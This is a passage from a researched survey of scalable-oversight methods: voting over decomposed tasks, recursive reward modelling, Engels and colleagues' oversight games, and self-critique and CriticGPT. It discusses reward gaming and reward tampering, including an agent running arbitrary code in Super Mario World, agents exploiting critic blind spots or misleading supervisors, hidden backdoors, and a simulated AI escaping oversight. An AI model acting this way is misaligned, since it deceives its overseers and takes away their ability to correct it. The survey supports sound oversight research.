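The chance of a perfect game is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. If the model makes one error in 1,000 moves, the chance of a perfect game is practically zero without voting, about 35% if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and about 99.9% if it must lead by three. The researchers required a lead of three, and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model even then, finished the puzzle without an error.

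Voting of this kind might prevent the small losses of accuracy that built up from level to level in the 2018 amplification experiment. But it corrects only random mistakes. If most copies make the same mistake, extra votes make it more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared mistakes by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

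The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They say the experiment tests whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. In preliminary work, they had models propose ways to split a problem and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into steps this easy, or whether finding the right split would take too much computation.

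In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the task. They store a long text in a programming environment, where the model writes code that divides the text, calls a model on each piece and combines the replies. The called models can make further calls, down to a set depth. When GPT-5 was the top-level model, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered its calls.

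| Task and main model | Model alone | Code, no calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare nearly all pairs of entries, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Label and count nearly all entries, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Label and count nearly all entries, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Answer questions about a body of code, Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

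Deeper splitting helped GPT-5 most when the answer depended on almost everything in the text. Qwen3-Coder often did worse with more depth because each further level gave it more chances to make mistakes in its code.

How the problems were divided mattered too. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%. It solved 50.6% with recursive calls, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to divide the problems. On the mathematical problems in the set, recursion without hints lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32.0%. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such techniques, describes the same trade-off. Splits designed by people are stable but rigid, while models adapt the split to the question but may skip a necessary step or add an irrelevant one.

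Recent theoretical work makes the separation between parts exact. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a call that pauses the model's current work and starts a new run, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same definition. The new run sees only the subquestion and returns only the answer. Ought's judges worked under much the same restriction, but this definition doesn't require anyone to judge anything.

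### When a model splits the judge's task

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, applied task splitting to evaluation. Their 3,957 items all had reference answers and included factual questions, possible deception by an AI system and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, Gemini divided each question into subtasks and answered them. Where Gemini was confident, the rater saw its answer filled in and could edit it. The rater did the remaining subtasks. Gemini then either split the unresolved ones further or combined everything into a final response for the rater to review.

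The majority verdict of three raters was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. The raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right when working alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions it got wrong. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans, 84.9% with the help compared with 89.7% without it. Splitting the task made people agree with the model more often, including when it was wrong.

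The raters had few parts left to judge. On the largest set of questions, which made up almost a third of the items, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Shi and colleagues also caution that they compared conditions without isolating the effect of the help. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of letting one model choose the subquestions and answer most of them. It is less relevant to Ought's original idea, in which people judge each part separately and a second expert looks for weaknesses.

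### Insight that needs the whole picture

A novel can build up resentment between two characters through dozens of remarks, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. The chapter summaries then omit the theme, and people who work only from those summaries can't recover it. Wu and colleagues give this as a case where splitting the task may be fundamentally limiting. Choosing the parts better would help with some books. In a mystery, once the ending reveals that a stopped clock was important, a person could send a helper back to look for it. But the person would only ask about resentment if they already suspected it was there. This is an example of Hubinger's worry that some problems need a flash of insight.

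Models that can read more at once remove part of the difficulty. GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, enough for many whole novels, so it can read the rest of the chapter and avoid confusing a dance with a marriage. But it scored only 0.1 on comparing pairs in a text of just 32,000 tokens, which shows that a model can take in a whole text without using all of it. Longer inputs help even less with evaluation, because the person judging the summary has not read the book.

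Christiano and colleagues reply that the trained model never has to split the problem this way and may learn to treat it as a whole. This is a good answer to the complaint that splitting is slow, but a weaker answer to the complaint that it misses things. If the person and the helpers overlook the resentment, their summary leaves it out, and a model that imitates them learns to leave it out too, even if it understands the novel well.

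The reply is stronger if the model makes suggestions and people check them. A model that has read the whole novel could propose the theme, helpers could look for signs of it in each chapter, and the person could weigh their findings. Confirming the theme might not require reading the whole book, even if discovering it does. But this approach requires training on approval instead of imitation, which brings back the danger of suggestions that only sound good. Checking part by part can also fail when the meaning of each part depends on the rest, as it did with the "slumming brats". And if the model no longer works in steps, people can't see the reasoning that Reppert and colleagues wanted to inspect.

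The experiments on long texts have not tested whether a model trained on answers assembled from parts can learn to do the whole task without splitting it. Wu and colleagues did not train a model to go straight from a book to its summary, because that would have needed a much larger context window. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 recordings of a larger one splitting up tasks. The small model learned to split tasks better, and its scores rose by a median of 28%, but it did not learn to work without splitting. A direct test would train a model on summaries assembled from parts, let it read whole books, and check whether it reports anything important that the parts had missed.

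## Recursive reward modelling: using trained assistants to evaluate the next agent

In recursive reward modelling, one agent does a whole task, such as writing a novel or designing a transport plan. The evaluation is split up, with agents trained earlier on simpler jobs helping a person judge the result. An agent here means a model that takes a series of actions, such as writing and running code or controlling a robot. The person, whom Leike and colleagues call the user, does not have to know how to do the task or how to split it up.

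### The scheme

Each round uses reward modelling, the procedure that taught the simulated robot to do a backflip. The user judges only results, so the agent has to work out which of its actions led to a good result. In Go, the agent would have to find the moves that decided the game, which is usually harder than seeing who won.

The rounds build on each other:

1. The user trains agent A1 on a task whose results the user can judge unaided.
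2. A1 helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A2. These assisted judgements train A2's reward model, and A2 learns to score well on it.
3. A2 helps the user judge A3, and so on. In general, agent A(k−1) helps with the evaluation of agent A(k).

The user still makes the final judgement about the agent, but an assistant can look up background information, summarise material that is too long to read, solve a small problem that the user has split off, write critiques, or interpret the agent's internal workings.

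The assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Otherwise the user would need an assistant as capable as A(k) to train A(k), and would have no way to train that assistant either. If every assistant has an easier task than the agent it helps to judge, the chain ends in tasks that the user can judge alone. For example, A3 might write a novel, A2 might assess how one character develops, and A1 might find every scene in which that character appears. The user can check A1's list against a chapter in a few minutes.

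Training the agents one after another is easiest to understand, but A1 stops learning before A2 starts. If A1 learned to summarise short, simple stories, its summaries may go wrong once A2 writes long books with several narrators. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better to train all the agents at the same time, so that each assistant practises on the kind of work it will help judge. The agents could share parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or even be copies of one agent in different roles. That would save work, but copies of one agent are also likely to miss the same things.

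With each level, the user leaves more of the detailed evaluation to assistants. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers assess the people below them with help from other teams. The user trains people at every level and gives instructions to the chief executive. If everyone is very competent, such a company can solve problems that no single person could solve, or even evaluate quickly. The comparison also suggests that the method could fail if agents learn to look good on whatever their evaluators measure, as employees in real companies do.

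### Judging a fantasy novel

To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, an unaided user would have to read a whole novel for every piece of feedback. Leike and colleagues propose an assistant that summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, summarises how the characters develop and assesses how well the prose flows. Each job covers one aspect of the book, requires much less writing than a novel does and could be done by most educated people.

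The user trains the assistant by reward modelling too. For plot summaries, this could mean reading two summaries of the same story and picking the better one. The user has to know the story to do that, so the assistant might start by summarising single chapters. Once the summaries cover whole books, the user needs help judging them, for example from chapter summaries, as in the book-summarising experiment. Jan Leike, the paper's lead author, later wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) that he wants people to be able to evaluate each kind of help separately before they rely on it to evaluate the main task.

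The user combines the assistants' reports into one verdict, which ignores any aspect the reports leave out. If nobody checks for originality, an agent that copied a published novel and changed the names would do well on plot, grammar, characters and prose. Copying is also easier than writing, so training would push the agent towards it. Leike and colleagues conclude that the list of aspects has to be exhaustive, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. An exhaustive list is hard to guarantee for a novel and harder for a transport plan, where the neglected aspect might be what happens to the tunnels in a flood.

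They hope to use the method on the list itself. One agent would propose how to divide up the evaluation, and another would suggest aspects that the proposal leaves out. The user could also judge a list by its results, for example by whether readers finish the novels that the trained agent writes. Neither remedy is certain to work, since both agents may overlook the same aspect, and some results, such as flooding in the tunnels, may not appear for twenty years.

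Their other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent checks the experiments, the clarity of the writing, the novelty of the work and whether the paper reports the results accurately. Scientists already do this for each other in peer review, so the division of the work is better established than for novels.

### Can a reward model learn what the user wants?

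The first of the scheme's two assumptions is that a system can learn the user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning works well on concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. They also point out that if any acceptable behaviour exists, a suitable reward function exists too, since it could reward only that behaviour.

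This shows only that there is something to learn, not that a reward model can learn it from a practical amount of feedback and apply it correctly in situations the user has never rated. Results varied even in simple games. Borja Ibarz and others compared learned rewards with real scores in nine Atari games. The two matched well in games like Beamrider and Hero but poorly in Breakout and Private Eye.

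Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments under *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the LessWrong post announcing the paper. People's judgement may be reliable only in conditions they are used to, and a very capable agent could change those conditions quickly. Even an agent that had learned the user's wishes perfectly would then be following wishes that no longer made sense. Leike agreed that this was important but considered it out of scope. The paper deals with one agent and one user because he thought that was the hardest technical part of the problem. Dai answered that the two problems are not so separate, since it is hard even to define alignment with a user whose own judgement is unreliable.

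### Is the assisted user really at an advantage?

Recursive reward modelling also assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and it depends on this assumption more than amplification by imitation does. If the assumption holds, a user with assistants has an advantage over an agent about as capable as those assistants, and can go on to supervise harder tasks.

Leike defends the assumption with examples from sport, consumer products, hiring and academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree may have missed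 the same flaw.

Leike also gives cases where evaluation is harder than generation. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Work designed to deceive can be much harder to judge than honest work. For instance, someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible will miss it. Reviewing a program may also be harder than writing one if the program is too dangerous to run, in which case the user might do better to rewrite it from scratch.

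An agent may also know something that it cannot explain. Leike discusses a hypothetical system that predicts biology well enough to design a drug but cannot show why the drug is safe. Equally capable assistants could not show this either, and trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. In such cases, he would generally reject work that comes without evidence, even though some of it will be good. This makes the system less useful, but he thinks the loss may be acceptable in safety research, where the system does not have to compete in a market.

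### Loopholes in the reward

Leike and colleagues discuss five challenges: the amount of feedback needed, situations unlike those the user has rated, loopholes in the reward, accidents too severe to allow even once, and agents whose behavior doesn't match a correct reward. Exploiting loopholes is called reward hacking, which takes two forms.

In reward gaming, the agent finds behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Leike and colleagues call this possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. In one Atari experiment, Ibarz and others froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed.

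In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, such as the user's feedback or the code. Super Mario World, for example, lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues consider the known examples somewhat contrived and say that good software design may be enough to prevent the problem.

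Continuing to collect feedback during training helps against gaming, because the user can give each new trick a low rating. With recursion, however, the user sees much of A(k)'s work through A(k−1), and may never notice a trick that fools the assistant. For example, if the assistant reports every sudden change of heart in a novel as character development, A(k) will learn to write more of them. Leike and colleagues suggest training agents to search for such weaknesses, so that the user can review the findings and add them to the feedback, but warn that this might require more feedback than is practical to collect.

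The user also has to decide whether to judge results or plans. An agent rewarded for results can gain by tampering with what the user sees, and it may do damage before anyone judges it. If the user approves plans in advance, the agent has less to gain from tampering, but the user may turn down good plans whose consequences only the agent understands. In one design from the 2018 paper, one part of the agent writes a readable plan for the user to approve, and another part carries it out.

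### Do errors grow from level to level?

Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train. They say that if the errors stay bounded and reward modelling produces aligned agents, one could argue, as in a proof by induction, that the whole chain is aligned.

To see how much that condition matters, suppose each level introduces errors into 2% of judgements. The table gives the share of wrong judgements at each level under different assumptions about what happens to errors from the level below.

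| Level | Inherited errors remain | Half of them disappear | They grow by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.0% | 51.9% |

If each of the ten levels has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. This is also the chance of a spoiled final verdict if one mistake is enough to spoil it and nobody goes back to look for it. For example, the assistant that lists a character's scenes might miss the one in which he betrays his brother. The report on his development would then omit the betrayal, and the user would judge the novel without knowing about it.

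If each level removes half of the errors it inherits and adds 2%, the error rate e levels off at 4%, the solution of e = e/2 + 2%, however many levels there are. This requires catching half of the bad help at every level. The user could check a random sample of reports against the book. Leike and colleagues suggest using several assistants together, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Copies of one model would probably catch far less than half, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

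An assistant's errors can become more common when the agent in training learns to exploit them. For example, an assistant might miss a kind of flaw that appears in 2% of ordinary novels. Once the agent gets higher rewards for novels with that flaw, it will write many more of them.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when a longer chain is worth having. In their model, a trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They rate both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the rating of the system it oversees is H, the overseer succeeds with probability

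1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Adding steps creates more chances to fail but makes the capability gap at each step smaller. Suppose the task favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides have the same general ability, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. In the simplest version of the model, where general ability helps both sides equally, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of four steps 33%, and one of ten steps 23%. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, a single step is best, but it succeeds only 1% of the time.

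To get realistic ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, one side trying to defeat oversight and the other to maintain it. They then calculated the success rate of the best chain for a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's job | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
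| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random wins half the debates, so even the best result is barely better than guessing. But the experiments tested only single steps, and the weaker side of each chain had no training as an assistant. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that steps in real chains may affect one another, which could make errors grow or shrink.

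### Was it already part of amplification?

According to the 2018 paper, recursive reward modelling can be seen as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. Commenting on Vika's announcement, Dai asked whether this made recursive reward modelling a subset of Paul Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already written about something very similar, including the recursion.

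Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure". While developing the idea, his team had understood amplification as something quite different, which the paper called "imitating expert reasoning". By then, he said, "amplification" seemed to cover debate and even AlphaGo, and it was not obvious to him what the term left out.

Christiano answered that iterated amplification is a very general framework that combines any procedure for making an agent more capable with any procedure for training a faster agent from the result. He said recursive reward modelling fits this description, but he understood that it "was arrived at mostly independently". In his view, debate did not obviously fit. He had introduced the framework mainly as a tool for analysis, and hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that happen to fit it.

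Another commenter pointed out that the team's blog post called the method an instance of amplification. Dai had seen that the paper cited Christiano's work, but he asked what was new, since an earlier post by Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively. Nobody in the thread answered him. The exchange is better evidence that the team found the idea independently than that the idea was new.

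Recursive reward modelling differs from amplification by imitation in what the model learns. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long people store them, then combine the answers. Imitation trains a model to reason in the same way. With recursive reward modelling, the agent can reach its estimate by any method, and the assistants help the user judge the result. Leike and colleagues expect imitation to make agents easier to understand and trust, but think it might not be economically competitive.

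This puts the method closer to approval-based amplification, with the same risk of rewarding work that only looks good. Recursive reward modelling also trains agents on the outcome of many actions, so an agent can learn a strategy that is rewarded only at the end, which a myopic model would not learn. The same ability could let an agent learn to influence how the user will judge it later.

### OpenAI's main direction

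Jan Leike worked on RLHF and recursive reward modelling (RRM) at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). By August 2022, OpenAI described its main direction for tasks too difficult for people to evaluate directly as "based on RRM".

OpenAI trained one model to summarise books, another to browse the web and supply quotes and links for checking facts, and a third to write critical comments on its own answers. It also worked on a set of coding tasks that unaided people would find very hard to evaluate. The book project came closest to full recursive reward modelling, because people used the model's summaries at one level to judge its summaries at the next. The web-browsing and critique models gave evaluators a single layer of help.

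OpenAI warned that an assistant could amplify its own biases or weaknesses, even subtle ones, which is again the problem of growing errors. It also acknowledged that even the least capable models that can help with safety research might be too dangerous to use.

Leike did not expect recursive reward modelling to work indefinitely, but he argued in his 2022 essay that it only had to work long enough to supervise the AI systems that OpenAI hoped would take over most safety research. The results with critiques had made him much more optimistic, because giving evaluators useful help had been easier than he expected.

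In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to pursue this plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The announcement, quoted in an 80,000 Hours interview with Leike, set a goal of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Besides help with evaluation, the programme included interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), adversarial testing, and research on whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

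The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. He said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, so the end of the team is not evidence that the method had failed. In a talk that July, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), he said that supervising AI on hard tasks still interested him most. He found this framing clearer than that of supervising an agent smarter than its overseers, although he considered the two equivalent in some sense.

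## Self-critique: training models to point out flaws in answers

Self-critique uses only one kind of assistant, a critic, whereas recursive reward modelling allows many kinds. In the original version of self-critique, the critic is the same model that wrote the answer.

### One model, six tasks

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly with summaries of one aspect of a text. In their example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does everything himself, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve". The question asks for a summary of the setting, and the answer leaves out the fact that the kingdom exists inside a video game. The model learns six tasks:

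| Task | What the model receives | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Text and question | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the king is the main character |
| Detect flaws | Text, question and answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | Text, question and answer | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge a critique | All of these and the critique | Yes, the critique is helpful |
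| Refine with a critique | All of these and the critique | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |
| Refine directly | Text, question and answer | A better answer, written without seeing a critique |

The model learned all six by imitating people. Contractors first wrote summaries, and a model trained on these produced new ones. The contractors marked whether the new summaries had flaws, and wrote critiques and corrections. The next model wrote its own critiques, and the contractors judged whether these critiques were helpful. By the end, the training data for this kind of summary included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

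Training one model both to write answers and to critique them keeps the critic as knowledgeable as the writer. A weaker critic could miss mistakes that the writer had the knowledge to recognise.

The two yes-or-no tasks also produce scores. If the model gives the answers "Yes" and "No" the probabilities P(Yes) and P(No), the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The model writes a critique on request even when the answer is perfect, so these scores are useful for filtering out bad critiques. For example, a summary about human rights policy misspelled "principles" as "principals", and the model wrote five critiques of that one word. Three gave the right spelling, and the model scored their helpfulness between 0.58 and 0.73. The other two suggested adding an "l" or an "a", and scored below 0.16. The human labels agreed with the model's scores on all five.

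### Do the critiques help people find flaws?

To test this, Saunders and colleagues collected three summaries for each question. Their best model wrote one, and a contractor wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to find. Two people who had not seen the text before reviewed each summary, listing as many flaws as they could and reading only as much of the text as they needed. One of them also saw up to eight critiques by the model, starting with the most helpful according to its own scores, and could copy, edit or ignore them.

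Reviewers with help found about 50% more flaws. On the model's summaries, unaided reviewers found at least one flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found one 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but the reviewers also found more serious ones. They took slightly longer because they had more to write.

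A longer list of flaws could also mean that people were accepting bad critiques. The misleading summaries help to rule this out, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them. In one, Israeli soldiers come to take away Yafa's mother, but in the original text they take Yafa's father. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, so even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws. The researchers also checked every other flaw that reviewers reported. They considered 71% of critiques valid when the reviewer had help and 73% when the reviewer did not, so the help did not make people noticeably less careful.

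Finding flaws is also only part of the judgement people make in RLHF, which is usually a choice between two outputs. Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure whether critiques improved that choice, using the combined verdict of five unaided people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made a single reviewer's choices significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been chance. The team dropped the experiment because it took too much labelling. The task left little room for improvement anyway, since people can evaluate one of these summaries in about ten minutes.

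### Do larger models write better critiques?

Larger models make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes that remain are harder to spot. Self-critique would stop working if models got better at producing convincing answers faster than they got better at criticising them. Saunders and colleagues looked for this in five models of increasing capability. The share of summaries in which reviewers found no flaws rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. When a summary had a flaw, larger models were more likely to write a helpful critique of it, even though the flaws in their summaries were harder to critique.

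The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks with known answers, which included adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to believe that the trend is fundamental. They also don't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, which could train the writer to produce flaws that the critic misses.

They then tested whether the model could use its critiques to improve its own summaries. Large models could, while small ones gained little or nothing. Revising with a critique produced better summaries than revising without one, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Revising several times without a critique and keeping the best version seemed to work even better for a similar amount of computation. There is therefore a stronger case for using critiques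 to help people than for using them to help the model correct itself.

### Flaws that a model detects but cannot state

A model may recognise that an answer is bad without being able to tell a person why, just as most people can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but would struggle to explain how. To measure this problem, Saunders and colleagues compare models' abilities to generate answers (G), discriminate between good and flawed ones (D), and critique them (C).

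They put these on one scale by having the model write two answers to each question and choosing between them in different ways:

- G is the average quality of an answer picked at random.
- D is the quality of the answer that the model itself scores as less likely to have a flaw.
- C is the quality of the answer that comes out better when the model critiques both and a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is.

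Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice. Both answers are right on 30 questions and both are wrong on another 30, so choosing between them matters only on the remaining 40. The model scores the right answer higher on 36 of these. On 20 of the 40, its critiques convince a person that the wrong answer is wrong. On the other 20, no critique shows the person which answer is right, so the person tosses a coin and is right 10 times.

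| How the answer is chosen | Right on the 40 questions that matter | Right on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random (G) | 20 | 50 |
| By a person judging the critiques (C) | 30 | 60 |
| By the model's own scores (D) | 36 | 66 |

The 10-point gap between G and C is what the person gains from the critiques. The 6-point gap between C and D represents flaws that the model detects but cannot convince the person of.

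These unstated flaws are dangerous if developers train on the person's verdicts. Suppose the model earns a reward whenever the person finds no valid critique of its answer. It then learns to avoid flaws that its critiques can explain, but an answer with an unexplained flaw still earns the full reward. The person sees fewer valid critiques and may conclude that the answers are improving, even though they still contain flaws that nobody can point out. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) calls reducing this gap a priority, and notes that it matters most for models that might try to mislead their supervisors.

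The developers could use the model's own scores as the reward instead, since D is higher than C. But the model learns to score from human labels. If nobody knows about a kind of security hole, people will label programs that contain it as flawless, and the model will learn to score them highly. A critic could still describe the hole, and a person could confirm that it exists. Saunders and colleagues therefore want critiques to be as good as possible, even where the scores currently work better.

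On the summaries, D was higher than C by about the same amount at every model size. Showing people eight critiques instead of one helped, but C still seemed to fall short of D. On the artificial tasks, D was higher on a logic puzzle, but C was higher on addition and reading questions. C can exceed D because it includes a check by someone who knows the truth, so the model benefits from trying critiques it has little confidence in.

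The gap on the summaries may also overstate how well the model can detect flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this contractor's summaries often have flaws. It would then score the summary correctly without having found a specific flaw to put in a critique.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a separate critic, CriticGPT, from the same starting point as ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning instead of imitation alone.

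In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location started with "/safedir", which is also true of files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could use a similar folder name and suggested a safer check. A reviewer might easily overlook this flaw but can confirm it quickly once it is pointed out.

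To reward a critic for finding bugs, someone has to know where the bugs are. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors plant them:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes it as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times, and makes the bug harder to find if the critic catches it every time.
3. The contractor compares three critiques by models with the description of the bug, and rates them all.
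4. The critic then trains on these ratings by RLHF.

Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to check the critiques against. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse. However, planted bugs tend to be more serious and harder for people to find than the bugs models make naturally.

For comparison, contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's training data reviewed the same code without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with natural bugs, they preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library involved.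 Some people could surely do better, but OpenAI was using these reviewers' judgements to train its models.

Training the model to point out flaws mattered more than the model's size. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs.

### Bugs caught and problems invented

A long critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also to include a trivial complaint or a bug that does not exist. These false alarms waste the reviewer's time and could lead them to reject correct code.

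McAleese and colleagues control the balance with a search. The critic writes several alternative comments, each attached to a quotation from the code, keeps the best two versions of the critique and extends them with further comments. After four rounds it has 28 candidates, and it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quotations

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per quotation, the short critique scores higher, at 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, at 2.9 to 2.6. Developers can change the bonus without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect data and train a model separately for each setting.

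The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The teams' reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of contractors working alone, but were no more complete than CriticGPT's critiques. They did contain fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's. The contractors contributed mostly by removing CriticGPT's mistakes, which works only as long as they can recognise those mistakes.

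CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The difference suggests that CriticGPT was good at choosing which answers to re-examine. It does not isolate the effect of giving reviewers critiques, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

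The code in these tests was short, and a comment could usually point to the line with the bug. In a large program, a bug may come from the way several files interact, and a critic would have to explain that interaction before anyone could confirm the bug. McAleese and colleagues also assumed that better reviews would lead to better models, but they did not train a model on the reviews to check.

### Training a critic without human critiques

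CriticGPT still needed people to plant bugs and rate critiques. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the critic trains on its own critiques instead. The starting model, Qwen2.5-72B, often approved wrong solutions to mathematical problems without really checking them, which Tang and colleagues call rubber-stamping.

One training method first gives the model a correct solution to study. The model uses it as a guide while going through another solution step by step, stops at the first mistake and writes a correction. The same model then checks the correction without seeing the guide, and the system keeps the critique only if the correction passes. The model then trains on the critiques that passed, again without the correct solutions, so that it has to learn to find mistakes unaided.

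About half of the 665,000 solutions received a critique that passed. The share fell from 92% on school-level word problems to 27% on mathematical olympiad problems, so the method produced the least training material on the hardest problems, where a critic has the most to learn. On tests that require finding the first mistake and correcting it, the average score rose from 37.8 to 45.0. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 58.9.

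Tang and colleagues consider this a form of scalable oversight because nobody has to supply correct critiques. The method still requires correct solutions, however, and there may not be one for a problem like planning a city's transport. The method could still help with such a plan if a critic that learns to find mistakes in mathematics also gets better at finding them elsewhere, but the tests covered only mathematics and science.

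### Critiques of critiques

If a person cannot tell whether a critique is right, another critic could comment on it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique is easier than writing one, that judging a critique of a critique is easier still, and so on.

In the first test of the idea, 32 graduates answered multiple-choice exam questions. A critic read two people's answers and reasoning, then gave their own answer. At the next level, another person read all of this and a second critique before answering.

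Accuracy rose at each level, but so did the amount of work behind each answer. A critique of critiques draws on five people's work, so the researchers compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort:

| Exam questions | One person | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
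| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

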